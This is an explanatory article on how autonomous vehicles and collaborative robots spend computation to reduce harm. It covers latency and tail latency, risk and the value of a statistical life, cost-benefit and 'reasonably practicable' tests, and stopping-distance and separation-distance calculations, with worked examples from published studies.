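# Trading computation for safety in autonomous vehicles and robots

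## How vehicles and robots use computation to avoid harm

An autonomous vehicle's computers turn readings from cameras and other sensors into steering and braking, with no human at the controls. Factory and household robots use such readings to move their joints and grippers. Either machine can injure someone if its software fails to detect a person, misjudges where the person is going or responds too late. More computation can make these mistakes less likely by allowing quicker responses, more accurate recognition and more testing. But it also costs money, uses electricity and takes time, during which the machine keeps moving. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second.

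### From the pedestrian to the brakes

A driverless car cannot detect a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars until a sensor takes its next reading. This takes up to 33 milliseconds for a camera that records 30 frames a second, and up to 100 milliseconds for a lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, at ten scans a second. More computing power lets the car process more frames, more cameras and finer images. When computing power is limited, engineers reduce the amount of data the car processes. For example, Baidu's driving platform, Apollo, uses its traffic-light cameras only where a stored map shows a traffic light, so the car misses temporary lights put up by road crews, according to *Leveraging Cloud Computing to Make Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (Schafhalter, Kalra and colleagues, 2023). Coarse images also take less time to process, but they may lose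 the small cues that matter at intersections, according to *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

Next, the perception software finds the objects in the sensor data and works out what each one is, where it is and how fast it is moving, while a separate localization module places the car on its map. A larger neural network might recognise the pedestrian from one visible arm and leg, where a smaller one would need several more frames, but the larger network takes longer on the same chip. Perception is usually the slowest step already, according to *VAP* (2024), a paper on protecting autonomous machines against computing errors. In the driving system of *Beyond Planning* (2026), perception takes about 16 milliseconds of every cycle, and the fast control path takes less than half a millisecond. Liu, Wang and Zhao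 (2023) observe in *COLA* that the detection software in current systems passes nothing on until it has processed every object in the frame, so it holds back the result for the pedestrian until it has also processed the parked cars.

A car's prediction software forecasts where moving objects will be over the next few seconds. A pedestrian, for example, might stop, keep walking, run or turn back. The software typically generates several possible paths and ranks them by probability, but the planning software often uses only the most likely one. With more computation, the car can also prepare for the unlikely paths, so it has a response ready if the pedestrian starts running.

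Planning means selecting a path and speed for the car itself. The candidates include braking hard in the lane, braking while steering left, and many variations on both. A rollout is a simulation of one future that could follow from a candidate action. Combining 20 candidate manoeuvres with 10 possible pedestrian paths gives 200 rollouts. A planner with time for only 20 has to leave out the other 180, perhaps including the one that matches what happens. Some systems then check the selected path against fixed rules and, if it fails, substitute a prepared fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop.

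Finally, the control module converts the path into brake pressure and steering angle and corrects the car as it drifts from the plan. This takes little computation, and adding more does little beyond making the corrections more frequent. *VAP* ranks control as the module that needs the least computation but is the most vulnerable to errors, and control's output goes straight to the brakes and steering.

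A robot arm that packs boxes beside a person goes through the same steps on a smaller scale. If a worker reaches into a box as the arm swings towards it, a depth camera detects the hand, perception separates it from the cardboard, prediction estimates where it will be half a second later, and the planner slows the arm or routes it around the hand. The gap between arm and worker must be at least the distance the arm travels before it responds, so faster computing lets the arm work closer to the person, or move faster, at the same level of risk. The arm can usually stop safely, whereas a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. Exceptions include an arm that has pinned someone's hand against a table.

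Some newer systems merge most of these steps into one neural network. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and instructions into vehicle or robot actions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write it as

a = H(F(x)).

Here x stands for the inputs (such as images, instructions and the vehicle's own speed), F for a large model that has learned from both pictures and text, and H for an "action head" that converts the output of F into waypoints or steering commands. This design is attractive because it draws on F's general knowledge. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a statement by the American robotaxi company, gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead, where the right action is to turn around even though the lane may be physically clear.

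Language models can have long and unpredictable response times because they often generate output one token, or word fragment, at a time, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes. Many designs therefore pair a slow language model for unusual scenes with a fast network or planner for hazards such as pedestrians. Waymo uses such a pair, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls vision-language models too slow for real-time control and describes their output as "hints" to the rest of the system.

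### Ways of spending computation

Each use of extra computing power helps with a different failure. A developer can use it to make a vehicle or robot react faster, run larger models, consider more possible futures or check its actions. The developer can also use it for duplicate computers or for testing before release.

Faster reaction helps most when the hazard appears late and close, as the pedestrian does. A larger model helps when something is hard to recognise or understand, such as a person in a costume or a police officer's hand signals. Simulating more possible futures helps when a person might do several different things and no single manoeuvre suits them all. These uses draw on the same computing power, so a chip that is twice as fast can roughly halve the delay or run a model about twice the size with the old delay, but not both.

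A second piece of software can check each plan before the machine carries it out. Waymo describes an independent layer that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws. Such a check can catch a planner's mistake only if its rules cover the mistake and its sensor data reveal it. Duplicate computers protect against a hardware fault, but they do not help if the software on both fails to recognise a pedestrian. According to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), its cars carry two computing units that normally work in parallel, and either can take over from the other.

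Testing before release uses computation where a mistake hurts nobody, and much of it takes place in simulation. If the simulator only replays a recording, the surrounding traffic moves as it did when it was recorded, whatever the tested car does. In closed-loop simulation, other road users react to the tested car, so when it brakes, the simulated driver behind it brakes too.

### Onboard and offline computation

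Onboard computation runs on the vehicle or robot while it operates, under limits on time, power and heat. Offline computation takes place before deployment or away from the machine, and includes training, simulation and mathematical proofs about the software. A training run can last for weeks without endangering anyone, whereas the onboard computer must respond within a fraction of a second.

A car's computer is also less powerful than a data centre's. It has to work within the vehicle's power supply and cooling, and makers seldom replace it after the sale because a recall is expensive. When Schafhalter and colleagues ran the same object-detection networks on an automotive chip and a data-centre chip of the same design generation, the data-centre chip was about three to eight times as fast. Both chips are now several years old, but car computers still face the same limits on power, cooling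 and replacement.

Offline computation can still improve the software that runs on board. The usual method is distillation, in which developers train a large "teacher" model and then train a smaller "student" model to reproduce its behaviour. Waymo uses distillation because its teacher models are too big to make real-time decisions in a vehicle. A data centre could also do computation for the car during a drive, over the mobile network. Schafhalter and colleagues propose that a car use the remote answer if it arrives before a deadline and otherwise use its own. Waymo, however, says that its driving system operates entirely on board.

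### Latency and its tail

Latency is the time from a sensor reading to the action based on it. The pedestrian's safety depends on a slightly longer interval, which begins when the hazard does. Liu and colleagues divide this reaction time into three parts:

t(reaction) = t(sensor) + t(module) + t(bubble).

The reaction time is the sum of the wait for the next sensor reading, the running time of all the software modules, and the time that data spends in a queue while a module is busy with earlier data. If these take 20, 100 and 30 milliseconds, the reaction takes 150 milliseconds. Developers often quote only the running time of the main neural network, which leaves out the steps that bring data to the network and send its output onwards. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore treats that figure as a lower bound, which can rule out a model for being too slow but cannot show that it is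 fast enough.

For safety, tail latency matters more than average latency. Tail latency is the latency of the slowest cases, for example the slowest 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If a car's latency is 100 milliseconds in 99 cycles out of 100 and 400 milliseconds in the remaining one, the average is only 103 milliseconds, but at ten cycles a second a slow cycle occurs about every ten seconds. Slow cycles also tend to cluster at dangerous moments, because a crowded scene gives the software more objects to process. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the longest delays in the test cars typically came in heavy traffic and near-accidents.

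### Risk and why it is hard to measure

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. For cost-benefit purposes the simplest combination is the product:

risk = probability of harm × size of harm.

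If a trip carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a collision that would cost $5 million, counting injuries, the risk is 50 cents a trip.

The guide further divides the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Onboard computation has little influence on how often pedestrians step into the road. It mainly helps the vehicle avoid or limit harm once they do, and it can also reduce severity, since a car that brakes late still hits at a lower speed than one that does not brake.

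Residual risk is the risk that remains after a safety measure. No amount of computation can eliminate it, and regulators do not require manufacturers to do so. UN News (2026) reports that United Nations rules on automated driving require manufacturers to demonstrate "no unreasonable risk". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft of one such regulation requires the manufacturer to argue with evidence that any residual risk is below an unreasonable level.

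Such evidence is slow to gather because crashes are rare. A crash requires a hazard, a wrong or late response, and a failure by everyone else involved to avoid it, and nearly all driving decisions involve no hazard. The self-driving car in *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021) issues control commands ten times a second. At an average of 30 miles an hour, it would issue 1,200 commands a mile, or 1.2 billion commands per crash if it crashed once in a million miles. A fleet might drive for months and record only a handful of crashes, so a drop from four to two may be due to chance.

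A record of no crashes is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If p is the chance of failure in one trial, the chance of N independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N when N is large. So after N independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless. If a car completes 300 test runs in which a dummy pedestrian steps out, and never hits it, the true collision rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, because a car with that rate would get through all 300 runs about one time in twenty. The rule requires independent trials, so ten commands issued within one second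 about the same pedestrian count as far fewer than ten trials.

### Bounded risk

Multiplying probability by harm can give a rare disaster the same value as a likelier but smaller accident. A one-in-ten-billion chance of a $5 billion disaster on each trip comes to an expected harm of 50 cents a trip, but hardly anyone could defend the one-in-ten-billion figure from experience. A risk is bounded when both its probability and the size of the harm have defensible upper limits. Multiplying the two limits gives a ceiling on the expected harm, which a developer can compare with the price of a faster chip or another month of simulation. The risk of a single collision is usually bounded, because the vehicle's mass and speed and the number of people within its reach limit the harm, while crash records and tests support an upper limit on the probability. The risk from a faulty update across a whole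 fleet, or from an attacker who adapts to each defence, may not be bounded, because one cause can do harm in many places at once and past driving gives no reliable limit on how often that will happen.

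## Weighing the price of computation against expected harm

A developer can decide whether extra computing power is worth buying by comparing its cost with the harm it prevents, as long as both are in the same unit. For a vehicle, a convenient unit is money per mile:

net benefit per mile = (harm per mile before − harm per mile after) − cost of the added computation per mile.

Harm per mile is the combined risk from every kind of crash, expressed in money. The "before" figure should describe the same vehicle without the added computation. The "after" figure has to include any harm the computation causes, such as crashes due to a longer stopping distance when a larger network takes longer to run.

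Returns on computation usually shrink as spending rises. Suppose a developer can buy four upgrades in turn, each costing 1 cent a mile, and that they reduce expected harm by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 cents a mile. The first two are clearly worth buying, the third breaks even and the fourth loses half a cent. Yet the four together save 7.5 cents for 4 cents, so anyone who looked only at the total would approve the fourth as well. If H(c) is the harm per mile that remains after the developer spends c cents a mile, spending should stop where

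−H′(c) = 1,

which is the point where the last cent of computation saves one cent of harm. This assumes that each cent saves less than the one before. If a network is useless below a certain size and valuable above it, the first few cents save nothing, and the developer has to compare the totals at each level of spending instead.

The same gap between average and marginal returns appears in the history of car safety. In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reports that its vehicle safety standards produced benefits of $17.3 trillion between 1968 and 2019 at a cost of roughly $1 trillion. That is an average of about $17 for each dollar, but the average includes some very cheap and effective measures. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle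 Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimate that seat belts alone prevented 14,653 deaths in 2019. NHTSA credits all its standards together with preventing about 40,000 deaths that year. A developer choosing a computer for a car that already has seat belts cannot expect anything like the average return.

Offline computation enters the formula differently because the whole fleet shares its cost. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on simulation for 10,000 cars that each drive 300,000 miles. The simulation then costs 3.3 cents a mile. With a million cars, it costs about 0.03 cents a mile, and even a tiny improvement in safety would justify the expense.

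### The value of a statistical life

To compare deaths with dollars, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The figure does not measure what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

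The current official US value of a statistical life is also $14.2 million in 2025 prices, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026). The value was $9.1 million for 2012 and has increased with prices and incomes since then.

Economists estimate such values from the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs and the prices they pay for safety products. Blincoe and colleagues mention estimates from a few million dollars to over $30 million, and say that most researchers' estimates fall between $5 million and $15 million. The department therefore recommends that analysts repeat their calculations with values 40% lower and 40% higher.

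The comparison should also include injuries. Blincoe and colleagues estimate the average cost of a critically injured survivor at $6.0 million, mostly for lost quality of life, and the cost of a death at $11.3 million, both in 2019 prices. Because injuries are so much more common than deaths, they account for 61% of the total harm from US crashes, while deaths account for 30%. An analyst who counted only the deaths that a computer prevents would therefore miss most of its value.

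### A worked example in cents per mile

Blincoe and colleagues estimate the total harm from US crashes in 2019 at $1.37 trillion, including medical care, lost work, damaged property, traffic delays and lost quality of life. Crashes killed 36,355 people that year, or 1.11 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.28 trillion miles of driving. The harm therefore averages about 42 cents a mile.

The death rate has since returned to almost the same level. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2025 prices, the harm would be more than 50 cents a mile, mainly because the value of a statistical life has risen from $10.9 million to $14.2 million. The 42-cent figure is therefore cautious.

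All the cost inputs are assumptions. The added computer costs $10,000 and lasts 300,000 miles, which comes to 3.3 cents a mile. It draws 1 kilowatt in a car that averages 20 miles an hour, so it uses 0.05 kilowatt-hours a mile. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 0.75 cents a mile. The total is about 4.1 cents a mile.

If the car without this computer causes as much harm as the average human driver, the computer pays for itself by removing about 10% of that harm (4.1 ÷ 42). If the car without it already causes 80% less harm than human drivers do, only 8.4 cents a mile of harm remains, and the computer has to remove about half of that to pay for itself. The 80% is another assumption, and Waymo's crash record is the nearest real comparison.

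The second case is closer to the choice developers face, because a car needs little extra computation to avoid some of the worst human failings. Blincoe and colleagues attribute 21% of all crash harm to alcohol and link 29% to distracted drivers, with some overlap. Even a basic automated driver can't be drunk or distracted by a phone, so crediting a bigger computer with preventing that harm would greatly overstate its value.

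The next table changes one input at a time. Its last two columns show how much of the car's remaining harm the computer must remove to break even.

| Input changed | Human-level harm per mile | Computer cost per mile | Reduction needed, car at human level | Reduction needed, car already 80% safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 cents | 4.1 cents | 10% | 49% |
| Value of life 40% lower | 27 cents | 4.1 cents | 15% | 77% |
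| Value of life 40% higher | 54 cents | 4.1 cents | 8% | 38% |
| Computer lasts 150,000 miles | 42 cents | 7.4 cents | 18% | 89% |

For a car that is as safe as a human driver, the computer looks worth buying in every row. For the safer car, whether it is worth buying depends heavily on the inputs. The bottom row could describe a private car that drives 10,000 miles a year for 15 years. A robotaxi covers the same distance much sooner, so a computer can be worth buying for a robotaxi even if it isn't for a private car.

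The 42 cents is also an average over very different roads. Koopman and Widen point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that Pennsylvania's death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A developer whose cars stay on city streets at 20 miles an hour should use the harm per mile on those streets, which could be well above or below the national average.

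### The British "reasonably practicable" test

The net-benefit rule lets a developer refuse a safety measure that costs slightly more than the harm it prevents. British workplace law is stricter, requiring employers to reduce risks to workers and others "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case against the National Coal Board, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice it requires is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

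The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, turns this into a ratio. A measure counts as reasonably practicable unless

cost ÷ harm prevented > disproportion factor.

With a factor of 1, this would be the same as the net-benefit rule. HSE has no fixed formula for the factor, but its nuclear inspectors start from 2 for low risks to the public, 10 for high ones, and up to 3 for risks to workers.

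HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Using British values from 2003, including about £1.3 million for a death, the expected harm over those 25 years is £9,283. Because so many people could die at once, HSE allows for spending up to 10 times that amount, so the company might have to spend about £93,000 to remove the risk.

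Suppose a robot arm that works beside a person has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a permanently disabling injury, which the checklist values at £207,200. The expected harm is £207 a year. A faster processor that halves the risk would reduce expected harm by about £1,040 over ten years, before discounting. Under the net-benefit rule, the factory should pay up to that amount for the processor. A factor of 3 for workers raises the limit to about £3,100.

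The factor would also change the car example, although the workplace test does not decide whether an automated car may use British roads. With a factor of 2, the car that is already 80% safer than human drivers would need the $10,000 computer if the computer removed 25% of the remaining harm, or only 5% with a factor of 10.

One argument against such factors is that the money might prevent more harm elsewhere. A company that spends £93,000 to prevent £9,300 of expected harm could in principle prevent ten times as much with a measure that just breaks even. But a company that saves the £93,000 need not spend it on safety. The factor also compensates for errors in the estimate. HSE notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and in such cases it does not accept a narrow failure of the test as convincing evidence.

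HSE also does not let a company use the calculation as its only argument, or as a reason to ignore established good practice. If duplicate computers became established good practice for some class of robot, a manufacturer could not leave them out just because it calculated a poor return. It would have to show that its alternative was at least as effective.

### Who bears the risk

Net benefit is a total, so it can be positive even when one group is worse off. According to Blincoe and colleagues, pedestrians and cyclists account for about 9% of US crash harm, which is just under 4 cents a mile. Suppose that moving computing power from a car's close-range cameras to its long-range ones reduces harm to people in vehicles by 3 cents a mile but increases harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 1 cent. Total harm falls by 2 cents a mile, while the risk to pedestrians and cyclists rises by about a quarter.

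Koopman and Widen argue that the public might reject automated cars even if they halved road deaths, for example if every remaining victim were a child getting on or off a school bus. They accept that automated cars should cause less total harm than human drivers, but they also want manufacturers to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, avoid negligent driving and follow industry safety standards.

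A developer can meet much of this objection by calculating harm separately for each group, rejecting any change that makes a group worse off, and applying the net-benefit rule to the changes that remain. This approach rules out some changes that would save lives overall. Britain's draft safety principles for self-driving vehicles include a softer version. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) invited comments on the draft in June. According to the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026), the vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" could allow a small increase. Parliament still has to approve the final version.

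Koopman and Widen describe a related problem they call a risk subsidy. In their example, automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the national fleet, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The cars are more dangerous with the automated driver on than with a person driving. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off. The "before" figure in the formula therefore has to come from the same vehicle, because comparison with an average car can make harmful software appear to save lives.

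Risk can also move between people today and people in the future. The blog post *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* argues that early caution leads to more deaths. Even a car that killed someone every million miles would kill about 100 people in its first 100 million miles, whereas a mature version could save more than 10,000 over a trillion miles. By this reasoning, if extra months of simulation delay the release of a car that is already safer than human drivers, the crashes it would have prevented count against the extra simulation. But the argument depends on the car eventually becoming safe. The post concedes that if it never does, the early deaths achieve nothing, and that the people at risk include bystanders who never agreed to take part.

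### Who pays for the harm

The formula counts harm to everyone, but a manufacturer does not pay for all of it. Blincoe and colleagues find that people not directly involved in crashes bear about three-quarters of the economic costs, through insurance premiums, taxes and traffic delays. Victims and their families suffer the pain and lost quality of life, which make up most of the total harm.

This can reverse the decision about the computer. The blog post on robocar development puts the insured cost of crashes at about 6 cents a mile and the full social cost at 29 cents, using older figures than those in the worked example. If a manufacturer paid only the 6 cents, it would buy the $10,000 computer for a car as safe as a human driver only if the computer prevented about two-thirds of the harm. For a car already 80% safer, only 1.2 cents a mile of insured cost would remain, so the manufacturer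 would lose money even on a computer that prevented every crash, although society would gain from one that prevented half of the remaining harm.

A serious crash can also damage a manufacturer's reputation, share price and sales. Uber stopped its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. But these losses depend on publicity. A death that makes the national news might cost a company far more than the official value of a life, while hundreds of minor injuries might cost it almost nothing beyond the insurance.

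Liability law can make the manufacturer pay for more of the harm, but only if the victim can show what went wrong. In *Fast or Accurate?*, Cooper and Levy (2022) examine this problem in cars that must trade speed against accuracy. One camera may detect a pedestrian before another, and engineers have to decide how long the car should wait for the two to agree. After a crash, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the car acted too soon, waited too long or had an unrelated software fault. Cooper and Levy propose that regulators require cars to record the data needed to distinguish these causes, which would also make expert analysis cheaper for victims.

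Cooper and Levy also want rules that apply before sale. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator has to collect much of the evidence for a recall itself. They give the example of General Motors, which concealed a faulty ignition switch for ten years. The switch led to at least 124 deaths in that time. A company could hide a decision to save money with a slower chip more easily than it could hide a broken part.

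Regulators can correct this without specifying the chip. HSE's test makes a company count the benefits to workers, the public and the wider community, but lets it count only its own costs. Britain's draft principles for self-driving vehicles instead describe how the vehicle should behave. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), the trade association techUK welcomes the absence of numerical targets. Under these principles, a manufacturer could choose the cheapest computer that lets its car drive like a "careful and competent" human. But such a standard gives the manufacturer less reason to buy a better computer once the car has passed, even if the better one would prevent more harm than it costs.

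### When the curve is unknown

The stopping condition depends on how quickly harm falls as computation increases, which developers rarely know. They can measure how many fewer pedestrians a larger network misses in recorded images, but some of the misses it avoids would never have led to a crash, and the extra delay might cause other crashes.

Road data would take a long time to show whether a better computer prevents crashes. Blincoe and colleagues count 22.9 million damaged vehicles in 2019, or about one for every 143,000 miles driven. Suppose a developer runs two fleets that crash at that rate and differ only in that one has a better computer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% drop in crashes at the usual 5% significance level, each fleet would have to drive about 210 million miles. If both fleets were already 80% safer, detecting the same 10% drop would take more than a billion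 miles each. If the better computer halved crashes in those safer fleets, detecting the effect would take about 34 million miles each. These figures include minor damage, so detecting a change in deaths would take far longer.

A developer without the full curve can still decide by working backwards from the price, as in the worked example. It is often easier to judge whether a computer could plausibly remove half of the remaining harm than to estimate exactly how much it would remove. If a review of past crashes shows that only one in ten involved late or mistaken perception, a computer that improves only perception cannot halve the number of crashes, and the developer can reject it without further measurement. If most of the crashes involved such errors, the developer can replay those crashes in simulation with the larger network to see how many it would have avoided.

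Working backwards from the price is possible only when the risk is bounded, so it does not help with losses that have no ceiling.

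## What computing delay costs in distance and collisions

An engineer can convert delay directly into distance, because a vehicle keeps moving until its brakes respond. A car that brakes for an obstacle first travels at its original speed v for a time t, while the sensors, software and brakes respond. It then slows at a rate a. Braking to a stop takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the whole stopping distance is

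d = vt + v²/2a.

A car moving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that responds in half a second travels 15 metres before it starts braking. If it then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it travels another 64 metres before stopping, for a total of 79 metres. A further 100 milliseconds of computing adds 3 metres.

If the obstacle is exactly 79 metres away, the car with the extra delay hits it. At that point it still needs 3 metres to stop, so its speed is √(2 × 7 × 3), or about 6.5 m/s (23 km/h). In general, when the gap was only just sufficient,

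impact speed = √(2av × extra delay).

Impact speed grows with the square root of the delay in braking, so the first few milliseconds add the most speed. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s if it brakes 10 milliseconds too late, and at 9.2 m/s if it brakes 200 milliseconds too late.

The extra 100 milliseconds makes little difference for most hazards. With or without it, the car stops in time for an obstacle 100 metres away and hits one 40 metres away, though the delay raises the impact speed from 23.5 m/s to 24.3 m/s. The delay turns a near miss into a collision only when the obstacle is between 79 and 82 metres away. A developer who wants to put a money value on a faster computer therefore has to estimate how many hazards appear at those distances.

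The developer can also compensate for delay by making the car drive slightly more slowly. At motorway speed, slowing down by 2% makes up for an extra 100 milliseconds of delay. A car that takes 0.6 seconds to respond has the same stopping distance at 29.4 m/s as a car that takes 0.5 seconds has at 30 m/s.

### Separation distance for robot arms

The same arithmetic determines how close a person may come to a moving robot arm. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, describes a method called speed and separation monitoring, in which the arm must stop before a person can reach it. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed the specification's requirements. If the person and the arm approach each other at constant speeds, the protective separation distance is

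S = v(h) × (T(r) + T(s)) + v(r) × T(r) + B + C + Z.

Here v(h) is the person's speed and v(r) the arm's. T(r) is the system's reaction time, T(s) is the time the arm takes to stop once it starts braking, and B is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for a hand that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor registers it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the usual assumption is a walking speed of 1.6 m/s.

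The reaction time appears twice because the person and the arm both keep moving during it. If the person moves at 1.6 m/s and the arm at 1 m/s, cutting the reaction time by 100 milliseconds reduces the required distance by (1.6 + 1) × 0.1, or 0.26 metres.

Suppose the system reacts in 0.2 seconds, the arm stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres, and C and Z total 0.2 metres. The required distance is 1.35 metres. Cutting the reaction time to 0.1 seconds reduces it to 1.09 metres. The factory could instead keep the distance at 1.35 metres and run the arm at almost 1.3 m/s, if the arm brakes just as hard.

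The reaction time in this calculation has to cover the slowest case, so a processor that halves the average delay but leaves the worst delay unchanged does not let the arm work any closer to people.

### How much delay each road user allows

An engineer can also use the stopping formula to calculate the longest computing delay that still avoids a collision, given the gap to a road user. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) calculates this delay for every road user around a simulated car to determine how often each camera's images need processing.

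Their model calculates the tolerable latency for another road user by starting with a delay of one second and shortening it in steps of 33 milliseconds until two conditions hold at some future moment. The distance the car covers while reacting and braking must be at most 90% of the distance available, and the car must have slowed to at most 90% of the other road user's speed. The model assumes the car brakes at 4.9 m/s² or slightly harder than it is already braking, whichever is greater.

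The reaction time is longer than the time needed to process one image, because perception software usually waits for several images before it accepts that an object is real. Hsiao and colleagues assume five, and write the reaction time as

reaction time = l + 5 × (l − l₀),

where l is the latency under test and l₀ is the system's current latency. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 60 metres from a stationary obstacle. The model lets it use 54 metres, and braking takes 41 of them. The remaining 13 metres allow a reaction time of 0.66 seconds. If the current latency is 33 milliseconds, the formula gives a tolerable latency of about 138 milliseconds, so waiting for confirmation uses up most of the time available.

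A camera may have several road users in view, and the one with the shortest tolerable latency determines the camera's minimum frame rate:

minimum frame rate = 1 ÷ shortest tolerable latency in view.

In the example, the front camera needs about seven frames a second. A side camera with nothing nearby might need only one.

Hsiao and colleagues tested the model with Nvidia's driving software in nine simulated scenarios on a three-lane road. They ran each scenario at 1 to 30 frames a second to find the lowest rate that avoided a crash, then compared that rate with the model's estimates. The last column of the table gives the sum of the estimates for the front camera and two side cameras at the busiest moment. At the standard rate of 30 frames a second per camera, the total would be 90 frames a second.

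| Scenario | Car's speed | Frames a second needed to avoid a crash | Peak estimate, three cameras together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle | 20 mph | 2 | 11 |
| The same at higher speed | 40 mph | 6 | 32 |
| Another car cuts in ahead | 70 mph | under 1 | 11 |
| Another car cuts in much closer | 60 mph | 3 | 9 |
| Close cut-in on a curve | 40 mph | 3 | 11 |
| Car 50 metres ahead brakes to a stop | 70 mph | under 1 | 32 |
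| Car two lanes away moves into the next lane | 40 mph | under 1 | 3 |
| Car ahead moves right and drives alongside | 40 mph | under 1 | 7 |
| Car from the right lane moves in ahead | 60 mph | under 1 | 10 |

The highest total is 32 frames out of 90, hence the paper's main finding that 36% or fewer of the frames were enough. The estimates for individual cameras were conservative, always above the frame rate at which the car started to crash.

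Hsiao and colleagues calculated this saving but did not test it by driving the car with a fast front camera and slow side cameras, because the test software could only run all the cameras at the same rate. The model also covers only objects that the car has already detected. A pedestrian behind a parked van does not raise a side camera's required rate until the camera detects the pedestrian, and a camera running at one frame a second could take a full second to do so. Hsiao and colleagues leave hidden and undetected objects to future work.

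In the model, a very high frame rate rarely determined whether the vehicle crashed. With 100 metres available, five frames a second were enough even at motorway speeds. With only 30 metres, some combinations of speeds required 15 or more, but in many of the worst combinations no frame rate could prevent the crash. The computing power saved on quiet cameras might therefore be more useful for running a larger network that recognises objects more reliably.

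### Delay on the road and its slowest cases

A 2019 field study by Zhao and colleagues examined delay in complete driving systems, recording more than 200 hours and 2,000 miles of driving by test cars from Pony.ai, a robotaxi company. Perception took 74% of the computing system's response time, most of it spent on lidar data.

The lidar delivered a new scan every 100 milliseconds. When the software took longer than that to process a scan, the total response time rose much more steeply, because each late scan also delayed the next one and every module waiting for the result. A computer slightly too slow for its sensors can therefore cause a much larger delay than the few milliseconds by which it misses each deadline.

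In one emergency, an SUV crossed an intersection at high speed just as the test car was about to enter. The test car recognised the SUV within one lidar interval and braked hard. According to Zhao and colleagues, slightly slower perception would have led to a collision.

The researchers wanted a measure that reflected such moments better than average or tail latency. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Safety Score*, the 2020 conference version of the study, define it as

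score = w × [α(θ² − t²) + β(θ − t)].

Here t is the response time for a single sensor frame, and the response window θ is how long the car has before it comes too close to another vehicle if neither reacts. α and β depend on the speeds and accelerations of the two vehicles and come from a published rule for safe following distances. The weight w depends on whether the car responds within the window. In the authors' preferred version, w is twice as large for late responses as for early ones, so a millisecond over the limit is penalized about twice as much as a millisecond under it is rewarded.

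The score has this shape because most emergencies in the road tests occurred when the response time exceeded the window, and responding faster within the window improved safety little. Using the score to divide work between processors led to a different arrangement from the ones with the best average, tail or maximum latency. But users set the weights, so the score can rank designs but doesn't give a crash probability.

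*COLA*, a 2023 study of tail latency by Liu and colleagues, quotes figures for a commercial vehicle travelling at 5.6 m/s. At its average latency of 164 milliseconds, the vehicle could avoid an obstacle 5 metres away, but at 740 milliseconds the obstacle had to be at least 8.3 metres away. The stopping formula gives a difference of 3.2 metres, close to the quoted 3.3, because the vehicle travels that far in the extra 0.576 seconds.

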